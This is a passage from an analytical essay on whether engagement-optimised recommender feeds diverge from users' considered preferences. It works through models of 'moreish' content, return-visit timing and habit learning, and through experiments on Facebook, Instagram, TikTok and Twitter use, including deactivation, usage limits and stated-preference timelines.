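| 30 | −5.7 | 60 |

On the moreish feed, satisfaction rises slightly with session length, peaks at nine items and then falls. A 30-item session contains only about eight items that the user wanted. On the other feed, the user wanted every item, so satisfaction rises steadily with session length. The two feeds have the same average session length, but the company can distinguish them by asking users how satisfied they are.

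If q is larger than p, long sessions mostly reflect lasting interest, and satisfaction eventually rises with session length. If p is larger, long sessions mostly mean that people couldn't stop, and satisfaction eventually falls. If the two are equal, about half the items in a long session are wanted, so longer sessions are better only if a wanted item is worth more than twice the time it takes (v > 2W).

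Real survey answers would be harder to interpret. The research on remembered pain and pleasure found that people looking back on an experience tend to ignore how long it lasted. The downside of a long session is the time it takes, so asking how enjoyable the session was could miss that downside entirely. Asking whether the time was well spent would capture it better. Pooling different people's answers can also mislead, since users with broad interests may have sessions that are both longer and happier. Satisfaction could then rise with session length across all users even though each user is less satisfied after longer sessions.

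A company could also ask people how much they had meant to watch. In the model, a user wants 1/(1 − q) items and watches p/(1 − p) more than that. If she meant to watch 5 and watched 14, the 9 extra items mean that p/(1 − p) is 9, so p is 0.9. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against trying to minimise this unwanted use, since a user who never opens the app has none. In the example where moreishness made items more valuable, the best feed for the user led to a little unwanted watching.

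A company can find some of the evidence without asking users. When a feed becomes more moreish, the first users to leave are those with the best alternatives. With v at 3 and q at 0.8, a session contains 15 units of value however moreish the feed is, so a user visits only if 15 is more than W times the session length. Suppose W varies evenly between 0 and 3 across the population. With p at zero, everyone visits and watches 5 items on average. With p at 0.9, only 36 percent visit, and they watch 14 on average, so total viewing is the same as before. A company that looked only at its active users would think their interest had almost tripled, unless it also counted visitors and saw that most had left.

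Changes to an app's design can be informative too. Kleinberg and colleagues treat a suggested break as an item with little value and little moreishness that doesn't satisfy the user's appetite. Suppose one item in ten is a break that has no value, never triggers System 1 and never satisfies System 2. The feed then behaves like an average of its items. On the very moreish feed, p falls to 0.81, v falls to 2.7 and q rises to 0.82, so the average session shrinks from 14 items to 9.8 and utility rises from 1 to 5.2. On the feed with no moreishness, the same breaks lower utility from 10 to 9.4. Breaks therefore help people who can't stop much more than they bother people who are enjoying themselves. If many users leave as soon as a break appears, the feed may have been keeping them longer than they wanted.

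Autoplay works in the opposite direction, making System 2 less likely to regain control between items. If turning it on lengthens viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. This inference assumes that the designer is right about how autoplay affects people, which the viewing data can't confirm.

Offering people a choice of what to watch next doesn't necessarily restore deliberation. In an extension of the model, the user scans several thumbnails and immediately takes any that appeals to System 1. If each has a 20 percent chance of appealing, the chance that at least one does is 67 percent with five thumbnails (1 − 0.8⁵) and 89 percent with ten. More thumbnails also give System 2 a better choice when it gets to choose. A company that picks the number of thumbnails by testing engagement will tend to show more than is best for the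 user. But a user who expects to get drawn in may become pickier when there are more options, and Kleinberg and colleagues find a case in which showing more thumbnails makes her better off and also shortens her visits.

### Learning from return visits

A company might be able to infer users' considered preferences from their behaviour if it measured a more informative kind of behaviour. In *System-2 Recommenders* (2024), Agarwal, Usunier and two colleagues, all then at Meta, propose looking at when people come back. They suggest that a useful visit gives people a reason to return for a long time afterwards, while one that merely leaves them wanting more may bring them back within hours but soon loses its effect.

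They describe her visits with a *Hawkes process*, a statistical model in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely. Seismologists use such models for earthquakes and their aftershocks. The rate at which she visits at time t is

rate(t) = μ + Σ [ α₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂s) ]

Here μ is her background rate of visiting, the sum runs over all her past visits, and s is the time since each one. The first term in the brackets is the effect of a visit's moreishness, and the second is the effect of its utility. Each α is the average number of further visits that the effect triggers, and each β determines how fast the effect fades. Agarwal and colleagues assume that β₁ is larger than β₂, so the effect of moreishness fades faster.

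In most of their simulations, β₁ is 4 and β₂ is 1. If a moreish visit has α₁ at 0.4 and α₂ at 0.1, and a useful visit has these values reversed, each triggers half a further visit on average. A count of return visits therefore wouldn't distinguish them, but the timing of those visits would. With time measured in days, the user's rate of returning right after the moreish visit is 1.7 visits a day above the background rate, compared with 0.8 after the useful one. A day later, the figures are 0.07 and 0.15.

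To learn which content has which effect, Agarwal and colleagues represent each item's features as a list of numbers. Each user has two such lists, one for what she finds moreish and one for what she finds useful. To score an item on either quality, they multiply its list by the user's list for that quality, number by number, and add up the results. They estimate both of her lists from the timing of her visits, and the company can then rank items by usefulness alone.

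They prove that enough data will recover both lists if the two effects fade at different speeds, the sessions are varied enough to reveal her response to every feature, and what the company shows her does not depend on when she has visited before. An ordinary recommender may violate this last condition, because it updates its choices after every visit.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on data simulated from the same model. The estimates improved with more data and with a wider gap between the two speeds, but the method could not separate the lists when the speeds were equal. Ranking by estimated utility reached the highest score possible in their set-up. Ranking by a mixture of both lists, which stood in for engagement, scored little more than half that once the lists conflicted even slightly.

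These results show that the method works on users who behave as the model assumes, but it may need a lot of data. In the test that varied the gap between the speeds, the researchers used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each for a single user. Someone who opened an app ten times a day would take about 280 years to produce that much data. The researchers suggest pooling data from users who behave alike, which would help, but the lists would then describe a group rather than an individual.

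The larger difficulty is that an effect that fades slowly may not be utility. The mathematics can separate it from one that fades quickly, but people also return for months out of habit, or because their friends are there. Agarwal and colleagues say they leave long-term addiction out of the model. They cite evidence that usefulness and long-term retention go together, and hope that their method will at least point in the right direction on average. That link seems plausible for a news site, but less so for a site that lists flats to rent, where a very useful visit may be the last one. Agarwal and colleagues also caution against just maximising the number of daily users, because a company could do that by making every session moreish enough to bring people straight back.

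Other researchers split clicks by their supposed psychology without making any claim about utility. In *Clicking, Fast and Slow*, Wu, Zhan and colleagues built a news recommender with an "intuitive" and an "analytical" channel. The intuitive channel processes headlines with an early layer of a language model, which captures words and phrases, and gives extra weight to whatever stands out. The analytical channel uses a later layer, which captures more of the meaning, and weighs everything equally. On records from the MSN News website, the system ranked an article a reader had clicked above one she hadn't about 69.5 percent of the time, compared with 68.9 percent for the best rival system. On a larger set of records, the figures were 71.8 and 71.0 percent. A company could use this slightly better predictor of clicks to find headlines that appeal to either channel. But the channels' names are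 an interpretation of how the software works, and these scores can't show that any particular reader clicked intuitively.

### What it costs to train one's own feed

Many people know that their feed learns from them, so they avoid clicking on things they don't want to see more of. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) asks how far ahead a user has to look for this to be worthwhile.

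In Shirali's model, a user's System 2 decides whether to start on a recommendation, and her System 1 determines how long she continues. The algorithm estimates what kind of user she is and updates that estimate each time she accepts or refuses. Shirali treats this as a game in which users commit to a way of responding and the algorithm maximises engagement given that commitment.

One of his examples is a woman who wants calm music while she works but is a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. Suppose the singer's music keeps her listening for ten tracks on average and calm music for four. If she always accepts both, the algorithm will play the singer. Calm music becomes the more engaging choice only if she accepts the singer less than 40 percent of the time, because 0.4 × 10 = 4.

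Refusing has a price, since even the singer is better than silence. Say that a session of calm music is worth 5 to her and a session of the singer is worth 4, and that she values each recommendation at γ times the one before, where γ is below 1. If she always accepts the singer, her total is 4/(1 − γ). If she refuses once, and that is enough to change what she gets from then on, her total is 5γ/(1 − γ). Refusing is worthwhile if 5γ > 4, so γ must be above 0.8. Shirali expresses this as a horizon of 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of recommendations ahead that she takes into account. In general she needs a horizon longer than

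r(b) / (r(b) − r(a)),

where r(b) is the value of what she really wants and r(a) is the value of the tempting alternative. In the example it is 5/(5 − 4) = 5. If her horizon is shorter, she goes on accepting the singer, and what she misses grows with every recommendation. If it is longer, she loses only a fixed amount while the algorithm learns.

The required horizon is longest when the two options are almost equally good, which is also when giving in once does the least harm. If the singer were worth 1, a horizon of 1.25 recommendations would be enough. If the singer were worth 4.9, the listener would need to look 50 recommendations ahead, but she would lose only 0.1 each time she gave in. These small losses can still add up over years of listening.

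She faces this burden only when enough other users prefer the tempting option for the algorithm to favour it by default. If her own tastes are common enough, she needs to do only a modest amount of refusing, or none.

Shirali then adds a button that lets her signal disinterest at a small cost c, such as the effort of an extra click. She no longer has to refuse the singer every time to make her preference known. She can press the button, still accept the singer almost 40 percent of the time, and get her message across. With c at 0.5, the horizon she needs falls from 5 to

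(5 − (4 × 0.4 − 0.5)) / (5 − 4) = 3.9.

The button helps less when the temptation is stronger. If the singer kept her listening for 40 tracks instead of ten, the 0.4 in this formula would become 0.1, and even a button that took almost no effort to use would shorten the horizon only to 4.6.

The result supports asking users what they want through controls such as a "not interested" button rather than a questionnaire. Pressing the button is an action that also states a preference, and it is a small sacrifice compared with giving up music the user half enjoys. Shirali assumes that users know exactly how much they value everything and that the algorithm knows how each kind of user behaves. He also assumes that System 2 fully controls whether they start using the app. Someone who opens an app without deciding to would find it harder to train her feed than his model suggests.

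### A user who learns habits

In all of these models the user has fixed tastes and impulses. Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, simulate a user who learns as she goes. They borrow from research on addiction, where modellers distinguish two ways of learning from reward. A *model-free* learner repeats whatever has paid off before. A *model-based* learner builds up a picture of what leads to what and plans with it. The simulated user does both, and values each action as

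Q = βQ(planned) + (1 − β)Q(habitual),

where β now stands for how goal-directed she is. Suppose that scrolling on has a habitual value of 8 and a planned value of 2, and that stopping has values of 3 and 6. She stops only if β is above 5/9. The formula has the same form as the weighted sum of feelings and reasons that fitted the cake and the posters, but here experience with the feed keeps changing the values in it.

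The simulated user moves between healthy activities, neutral ones, brief social media use, prolonged use and its unpleasant after-effects. A brief visit has a 50 percent chance of turning into a long one. Livella and colleagues ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each kind of user. With a recommender that only maximised engagement, most users who found the bulk of the content addictive ended up choosing short-term rewards too often, a pattern the researchers call addicted. Users who found most of the content non-addictive gradually left, and few users settled into moderate use.

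The researchers then split the recommender into two modules. One earns a point when the user accepts a recommendation and loses a point when she rejects it. The other earns a point when she avoids content and loses one when she stays too long. This reduced addiction, but over time many users quit the platform. Slowing down the first module's learning made moderate use more stable. Letting both modules learn from every interaction worked best, and it continued to work when the researchers increased the content options from 4 to 16. They conclude that a company could reduce compulsive use without giving up engagement.

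The second module applies a rule that long sessions are bad, so it needs no survey or estimate of what each user wants. This standard is cruder than anything in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. The rule is correct in the simulation because the researchers attached after-effects to prolonged use. But it would penalise the feed that was interesting for longer, where a session of 14 items was worth 28. Livella and colleagues acknowledge that they used synthetic data and a simplified user, and that some addiction persisted under difficult conditions.

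### Whose utility the models count

Each of these models includes a measure of the user's welfare, and the researchers chose what counts toward it. Kleinberg and colleagues base the user's utility on System 2 alone. They give System 1 its own payoff but use it only to determine whether she continues.

This choice matters a good deal in the example of the very moreish feed. The user watches nine items after System 2 has had enough, and each costs her 1, which is why her utility falls from 10 to 1. Suppose she enjoys those items anyway, and that the enjoyment in each is worth e. If it counts towards her welfare, as hedonists think it should, her utility is

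10 − 9(1 − e) = 1 + 9e.

With e at 0.5, the session is worth 5.5. With e at 1, it is worth 10, the same as on the feed with no moreishness, and the nine extra items have done her no harm. If she craves the items without enjoying them, the state Berridge describes, e is about zero and the original calculation still holds. Session length and the number of items she would say she hadn't meant to watch are the same in all three cases.

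The other models depend on similar decisions. Agarwal and colleagues treat utility as whatever brings people back after a delay, Shirali assigns each user a reward for each kind of content, and Livella and colleagues define healthy and harmful states in advance. So none of these results is evidence for step B, the claim that controlled processing tracks welfare better.

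## How much platform use is automatic or unwanted?

Kleinberg and colleagues' model allows for feeds that are hardly moreish and for feeds that are almost impossible to leave, but it doesn't establish which kind people use. Step C is the claim that engagement records *mainly* automatic processing, so it depends on how much use is automatic. Some researchers have tested how far quick choices differ from slower ones, and others have estimated how much of their own use people would have ruled out in advance. Unwanted use need not be automatic, and someone who reaches for her phone without thinking may be glad she did.

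### Choosing films in a hurry

In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tested whether algorithms learn more prejudice from hurried choices than from unhurried ones. Before the Facebook audit that Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite, they ran a laboratory task. They showed 981 Americans a list of films, three at a time, and asked them to choose four. Each film came with a recommendation from a stranger, whose randomly assigned name suggested a particular race and gender. Some participants had five minutes, were warned that this was not much time, and saw a clock that counted down in milliseconds. Others had 15 minutes, were told that this was plenty, and saw a clock that counted in minutes.

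Participants were more likely to pick a film if the name attached to it suggested someone of their own race or gender. The difference was 3.1 percentage points for those in a hurry and 1.4 points for those with plenty of time. Both groups picked films with other names a little under 18 percent of the time. The researchers then trained one ranking algorithm on the hurried choices and another on the unhurried ones, and had both rank films for the same people. The algorithm trained on hurried choices placed films with own-group names 2.7 places above the rest, and the other placed them about one place above.

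A second experiment, with 753 white men, is harder to interpret. Their choices favoured own-group names by 0.8 points without time pressure and by 0.5 points with it, and chance could easily explain both figures. Yet the algorithm trained on hurried choices again favoured own-group names more, by 3.3 places compared with 1.9 for the algorithm trained on unhurried choices. Agan and colleagues point out that an algorithm averages over many similar choices, so its rankings can reveal a bias too faint to detect in the choices themselves. This may explain why both algorithms were biased, but it doesn't explain as well why the one trained on hurried choices was more biased, because the men's own choices were, if anything, slightly less biased under time pressure. Averaging can also turn a chance pattern in the training data into a consistent one. So only one of the two experiments shows that time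 pressure made people's own choices more biased. However, five minutes for four films is slow compared with scrolling, and a stronger test might have found more of an effect.

In a third experiment, white men chose in a hurry from films listed either at random or in an order set by an algorithm trained on earlier hurried choices. They chose films with own-group names more often, by 0.8 points with the random list and about 4.3 points with the algorithm's list. The effect was larger with the algorithm's list because people tend to choose from the top. Clicks therefore reflect the algorithm's ranking, however carefully the user chooses.

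### Two Facebook rankings

For the American audit, 662 Facebook users shared their screens over Zoom. Research assistants went through the first 60 posts in each person's News Feed and noted each poster's apparent race. Participants rated these people's posts from 1 ("can skip") to 7 (definitely want to see). For 436 participants, the assistants also recorded the first 60 friend suggestions from Facebook's People You May Know tool. The researchers repeated the audit with 200 users in India, where they compared Hindus and Muslims.

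The table shows how many places higher Facebook ranked people from the user's own group, after allowing for the user's ratings.

| | News Feed | People You May Know |
|---|---|---|
| United States, by race | 1.19 | No detectable difference |
| India, by religion | 1.11 | No detectable difference |

The feed responded only weakly to what users said they wanted, so a difference of one place in 60 is not trivial. In the American audit, a one standard deviation increase in how much a user wanted to see a post moved it up only 1.7 places. Being written by someone of the user's race therefore had about the same effect on a post's rank as a 0.7 standard deviation increase in wanting to see it (1.19 / 1.69). Participants rated posts by the two groups almost equally. When the researchers asked 50 of them what the study was about, nobody mentioned race.

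The results for People You May Know are more conclusive in the United States than in India. The American data rule out with reasonable confidence any bias larger than about 0.2 places. In India, the study could have missed a bias of up to 0.84 places, which is not far below the 1.11-place bias in the News Feed.

Researchers surveyed 300 Americans to check whether people deliberate more when adding friends than when reacting to posts. Respondents reported more deliberation about adding friends on all nine measures, but the combined difference was a modest 0.22 standard deviations. The result also depends on people being able to report how little they were thinking.

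Agan and colleagues acknowledge that the two algorithms differ in other ways and that they couldn't inspect either one. The News Feed can learn from a user's history with each friend, whereas People You May Know suggests people she has not yet befriended. If her closest friends tend to share her race, the News Feed might favour their posts because she often replies to them, and those replies might be deliberate. The bias persisted when the researchers excluded posts by family members, but this left in posts by close friends who aren't family. Participants rated how much they wanted to see each post, but only how familiar they were with each suggested friend, so the audit can't show whether People You May Know suggests the friends they want.

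The audit is still decent evidence that automatic behaviour contributes to this bias. But slower choices don't always favour outsiders, since people may deliberately prefer to see less of their political opponents.

Agan and colleagues also asked 576 adults about social media, streaming and shopping sites, and found large differences in how carefully people considered different actions on the same platform. They suggest using these differences to estimate what people would choose deliberately. Suppose that users watch own-group videos 6 points more often than other videos but comment on them only 4 points more often, and that commenting is half as automatic as watching. If the gap grows linearly with automaticity, halving the automaticity removes 2 points, so removing all of it would remove 4 points and leave a preference of 2. The method relies on this assumption of linearity, but it would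 let a company make some use of step C without treating all engagement alike.

### Paying people to scroll less

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) estimated how much use is unwanted, but did not measure how automatic it is. They define a *self-control problem* as using an app more than one would have chosen to in advance. In 2020, they recorded the phone use of 1,933 American adults, who spent an average of 153 minutes a day on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They call all of this social media, though web browsing includes much else.

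They offered a randomly chosen quarter of participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from this use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent, which suggests that people valued much of it at less than $2.50 an hour. After the payments stopped, these participants still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others over the next three weeks and 12 minutes less over the three weeks after that, evidently because using them less had weakened the habit.

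Separately, the researchers gave 60 percent of participants a tool for setting daily limits on their own apps. A new limit took effect the next day, so people set it before they were tempted to use the app. They had no financial incentive to set one, but 89 percent chose a limit that would have restricted their usual use, and 78 percent still had such a limit over three weeks after the last survey. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. On average, they were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks, which suggests that some were unhappy with how much they used their phones.

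The best-known result of the study is that self-control problems account for 31 percent of use. The calculation starts from the first three weeks with limits, when use fell by 24.3 minutes a day. Allcott and colleagues treat this as the direct effect of removing temptation. The full effect should be larger, because using less now weakens the habit and so reduces later use. The bonus gives an idea of how much larger. About 19/56, or 0.34, of the original reduction carried over into the next three weeks. From the later decline to 12 minutes, the researchers estimate that about 0.30 of the accumulated habit survives from one three-week period to the next. In the long run, each minute of daily use therefore sustains about

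0.34 / (1 − 0.30) ≈ 0.49

further minutes. Removing 24.3 minutes also removes 0.49 of that amount, then 0.49 of the second amount, and so on:

24.3 × (1 + 0.49 + 0.49² + …) = 24.3 / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day,

which is 31 percent of 153.

About half of the estimate comes directly from the effect of the limits, and the other half comes from the model of habit. The model predicts that the effect of limits will grow as habits weaken, but it shrank slightly, to 19 minutes a day in the final week. The estimate may also be too low, because the researchers assume that the limits removed all temptation, although many participants could postpone them, and most of their alternative estimates are higher. But they guided people through setting the limits, which probably increased the effect. About 12 of the 22 minutes went to other apps on the same phone, so some of the unwanted use may have moved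 to those apps.

People vary widely around this average. *Digital addiction*, a later policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), reports that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. A company that discounted everyone's watch time by a third would misjudge both groups.

The 31 percent estimate doesn't measure how much use is automatic. In the researchers' model, temptation is whatever makes someone use more than she would have chosen beforehand, whether she acts on reflex or thinks it over and gives in. Habit means only that use today increases demand tomorrow, which could happen because she has made friends on the app. Participants with the bonus or the limits did report using their phones less mindlessly, so the automatic and unwanted parts probably overlap. But the automatic share could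 be well above 31 percent if people are content with much of what they do without thinking, or below it if they often give in knowingly.

Nor does a third of use being unwanted mean that people lose a third of the value. Allcott and colleagues estimate that temptation acts like a subsidy of $1.09 an hour. The first minute beyond what someone had planned is almost worth her time, and only the last one costs her the full rate, so the average loss is half the rate. For 24.3 minutes, or 0.405 hours, this comes to

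½ × 0.405 × $1.09 ≈ $0.22 a day,

or $4.62 over three weeks. Scaled up to all American users, the 2026 brief puts the loss at about $20 billion a year, while estimates of the value people get from a single platform range from $50 billion to over $300 billion. These sums take choices made in advance as the measure of welfare, as step B does, and they leave out any harm or benefit that builds up over the years.

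### Leaving altogether

If much platform use were bad for people, we might expect them to feel better after quitting, and they do, but only slightly. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment of this kind, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers paid 27 percent of the users to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the 2020 American election, and paid the rest to deactivate for only the first of those weeks. Afterwards, they asked the users how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

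The longer break from Facebook improved an index of these feelings by 0.060 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. For Instagram, the improvement was 0.041 standard deviations, which was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for testing multiple outcomes. By comparison, the average psychological intervention in one meta-analysis improved emotional state by 0.27 standard deviations. In a 2020 experiment by some of the same researchers, four weeks without Facebook raised a broader index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations.

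Quitting removes the use people value along with the use they regret, so a small net benefit could come from large gains and losses that nearly cancel out. The net benefit also depends on what people do instead. Those who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other phone apps, and those who left Facebook spent most of it that way, so the experiment mostly compared one app with another. The participants also knew they were in an experiment, and all of them were willing to leave for $25 a week, so they may have had less to lose than other users.

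The experiment in which people were paid to cut down had similar results. The bonus raised well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because people could concentrate better, and had no clear effect on happiness or anxiety. Such results give a hedonist reason to doubt that the unwanted third of use causes much misery, at least over a few weeks. We can't tell from them how much thought people gave to that use.

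### Pages that users never got round to changing

People's behaviour can depart from what they want because of impulse, but also because nothing prompts them to reconsider an old choice. In the Tel Aviv University working paper *Frictions in News Consumption*, Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman (2026) studied the news pages that more than 3,000 American Facebook users follow. Participants followed pages that were more partisan and less reliable than they said they wanted. They said they had mostly started following these pages after suggestions from friends and the platform, rather than by searching for them.

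The researchers reasoned that if users had chosen their pages carefully, new information should change their minds, but a reminder to choose should not. They prompted some participants to make changes and let them follow popular news pages or unfollow their current ones with a single click. Others received information about how reliable various outlets were, but no prompt. In the first group, 71 percent added or removed at least one page, while the researchers detected no effect in the second. When the researchers combined the prompt with the information, the pages people followed became more reliable on average.

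Changing a single page is weak evidence of a deliberate choice, and a list of popular outlets is an outside suggestion, so some participants may have exchanged one passive choice for another. The changes lasted at least four weeks, but inertia could have preserved the new pages just as it had the old ones. The stronger evidence is that people's pages moved closer to what they had said they wanted, and that they later reported more trust in and satisfaction with the news on Facebook. In another group, the researchers gave up their access to participants' pages while the participants made their changes, and asked for it back later. The results were similar, so people were probably not just trying to please the researchers.

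A user may follow a page once, with little thought, and the feed may then treat that as a sign of interest every day for years. This supports the general idea behind step C, that behaviour can be a poor record of considered preferences. But the user isn't giving in to an impulse each day, and may not be making a decision. The experiment supports occasionally prompting users to choose as a remedy, which changes their behaviour instead of discounting it in favour of survey answers.

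### Staying because everyone else does

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, offer an explanation of unwanted use that requires no failure of deliberation. A student may wish an app didn't exist and still be right to use it, because being the only one without it would be worse than using it. In experiments with real incentives, college students placed a positive value on TikTok and Instagram by the standard measure, which takes other people's use as given. The value became negative once the researchers counted the harm that popular apps do to people who stay off them.

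According to a University of Chicago summary of *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, users would on average need to be paid $59 to leave TikTok if everyone else stayed, but would pay $28 to have everyone, themselves included, leave. For Instagram, the figures were $47 and $10.

A student with both of the average TikTok valuations would pay $28 for a world without the app. If that world is worth zero to her, her present life with TikTok is worth −$28. Quitting while others stayed would make her another $59 worse off, at −$87. She is therefore better off staying, and thinking about it longer would not change that. Her watch time correctly shows that she prefers using the app to quitting alone, and she is also sincere when she says she wishes it would disappear.

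The summary estimates that 64 percent of active TikTok users and 48 percent of active Instagram users are worse off because the apps exist. Tech and Social Cohesion's *I'll pay money to get rid of social media* reports 60 percent for TikTok and 46 percent for Instagram, from a 2024 version of the study. Students on a campus may depend on a shared app more than most people do, so the shares could be lower elsewhere.

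This explanation can't fully replace the one based on self-control problems. A student whose only problem is that everyone else is on TikTok wouldn't want a limit on her own phone, since it would only bring her closer to being the one person off the app. Yet most participants in the *Digital Addiction* experiment set such limits when offered them. And someone who only lacks self-control has little reason to pay for other people to quit. Many users probably have both problems, and Allcott and colleagues suggest that the two reinforce each other, because one person's excessive use makes it harder for her friends to stay away.

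The distinction also affects what a company should ask. If it asks the student whether she is glad that TikTok exists, it will learn almost nothing about which video to show her next. Ranking videos differently cannot free her from the trap, though a better ranking might make her time on the app less unpleasant.

### What regret can show

A user who regrets an evening on her phone could be in any of these situations, and each calls for a different remedy.

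| What happened | Was the use automatic? | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| The next video started before she thought about stopping | Yes | A pause |
| She knew it was late and gave in | Not necessarily | A limit set beforehand |
| She never reviewed the pages she follows | There was no fresh choice | A prompt to review them |
| Her friends are all on the app | Not necessarily | Everyone leaving together |

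Regret is evidence of automatic use only if people regret automatic sessions more often than deliberate ones, and none of these experiments measured how often people regret each kind. If 100 of 200 sessions were automatic, and people regretted 30 percent of those and 15 percent of the others, two-thirds of the regretted sessions would be automatic (30 of 45). But a company that used regret to measure automaticity would miss 70 of the 100 automatic sessions. Many sessions, like most of those in Ahmed and colleagues' study, may also be too short for anyone to remember well enough to regret.

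A delay would test this more directly. In the *Digital Addiction* experiment, some participants could override their limits at once, while others had to wait two, five or 20 minutes, or could not override them at all. If a user no longer wants to continue after two minutes, her urge was probably brief, though she may just have found the wait annoying. If she waits and then watches for another hour, she has at least had time to think about it, even if she regrets it the next morning. Allcott and colleagues are comparing these groups in a separate study, which had not appeared when they published their brief in June 2026.

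## Do feeds ranked by considered preferences differ from feeds ranked by engagement?

A company may know which sessions its users regret without knowing what to show them instead. Whether it ranks posts by clicks or by people's considered answers matters little if both favor much the same posts. Researchers have compared the two by asking people about posts from their own feeds, having people put together a feed themselves, and recommending articles that people would ideally want to read. All of these studies rely on stated preferences, some of which people had thought about much more than others.

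### What Twitter's algorithm selected

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) audited Twitter (now X). Over two weeks in February 2023, 806 American users completed 1,730 surveys. For each survey, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm had picked for the user, and hid them from her at first. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts she followed. She then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

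The baseline is the reverse-chronological timeline, which shows the latest tweets from accounts the user has chosen to follow, without further selection by the algorithm. The algorithm still has some influence on it, because people tend to follow accounts they have come across in the ranked timeline.

The table shows how the engagement timeline differed from the chronological one. *Out-group animosity* means hostility towards the right in a left-leaning tweet, or towards the left in a right-leaning one.

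| | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Out-group animosity | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

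Some of these differences are smaller than they sound, because the standard deviation here measures how much one user's average timeline differs from another's. On a scale from 0 (not at all angry) to 4 (extremely angry), the average anger rating per tweet rose from 0.35 to 0.55. The share of tweets expressing out-group animosity rose from 8.5 to 11.6 percent. Readers of the engagement timeline reported feeling happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected them to feel happier but less angry, sad and anxious, because they assumed that Twitter tunes its algorithm to bring people back.

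The last two rows show whether users wanted to be shown tweets like the one in front of them, with "yes" scored as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1. The engagement timeline scored about 0.02 higher overall than the chronological timeline, equivalent to two tweets in every hundred moving from "indifferent" to "yes". Its political tweets scored about 0.065 lower than those in the chronological timeline, equivalent to six or seven in every hundred moving from "yes" to "indifferent". They still averaged 0.47, so users said "yes" to them far more often than "no".

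Twitter's own tests found that the engagement timeline increases the time people spend on the platform, and *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that switching users from a chronological to an algorithmic feed increased their engagement. So the algorithm gets people to use the platform more without finding them tweets that they say they value much more, as Kleinberg and colleagues' model predicts for a moreish feed. But people could still be better off if they read more tweets and each is worth as much to them as before, and asking about single tweets can't show whether the extra time was worth it.

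### A timeline built from answers

Milli and colleagues then used the survey answers to build a third timeline for each user. They pooled the tweets from that user's other two timelines, ranked them by the user's scores of 1, 0 or −1, and kept the top ten, breaking ties at random. They treat this analysis as exploratory, and nobody used the third timeline as a feed.

The pool of tweets was small. The two original timelines shared 2.35 tweets on average, which left about 18 different ones. Ten picked at random from those 18 would include five or six from the engagement timeline, so the new timeline could hardly differ much from it.

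Ties must also have been common. Suppose a user answers "yes" to 11 of the 18 tweets, "indifferent" to 5 and "no" to 2. Her average is 0.5, close to the study's average. Her stated-preference timeline then consists of ten tweets picked at random from the eleven she said "yes" to. The method leaves out tweets she doesn't want, but it can't rank the tweet she would most like to see above one she would merely be glad to see.

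Even with these limits, posts in the stated-preference timeline expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness than posts in the engagement timeline, and readers reported the same differences in their own emotions. The posts were also less partisan and contained less out-group animosity.

The lower animosity came almost entirely from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Suppose a liberal user's engagement timeline contains two tweets attacking conservatives and two attacking liberals. If she says "no" to the attacks on liberals, her new timeline has half as much hostility, but she still sees both attacks on conservatives. Most of the fall in partisanship likewise came from dropping tweets by the other side. Milli and colleagues found no significant difference between the two timelines in how the tweets made readers feel about either political side.

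In Agan and colleagues' Facebook audit, ranking by users' stated preferences would have shown them more posts by people of another race or religion, whereas on Twitter it showed them fewer posts from the other political side. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly a deliberate preference and not just an automatic bias.

There are other possible explanations. A tweet from the other party may well attack the reader's party, whereas a post by a friend of another race seldom attacks the reader's race. People are also more willing to tell a researcher that they would rather not hear from the other party than to say the same about another race. And the engagement algorithm had picked about half of the tweets in the pool, so users might have welcomed civil tweets from the other party if the pool had contained more of them. In any case, we can't assume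 that more deliberate choices will make people more open to outsiders.

Whether this counts against the stated-preference timeline depends on whose good we are considering. Citizens who hear only their own side may understand their opponents less well, which is bad for a democracy. But the four-step argument is about the user's own welfare, and a user may be better off not seeing strangers insult people like her.

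A company could reduce hostility in a feed ranked by users' answers by changing how it breaks ties. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without out-group animosity, the timeline contained much less hostility and no longer showed people more tweets from their own side. Many tweets tie on a three-point scale, so the tie-breaking rule can change the feed a lot without going against anyone's answers.

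The sample leaned left by more than three to one and was younger than Twitter's users as a whole. Milli and colleagues also had GPT-4, a language model, judge the tweets' emotions and politics, and the results were similar, so the findings are less likely to merely reflect how these readers see their political opponents. This check doesn't cover which tweets the readers wanted to see, since only they could report that.

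### Choosing for someone else

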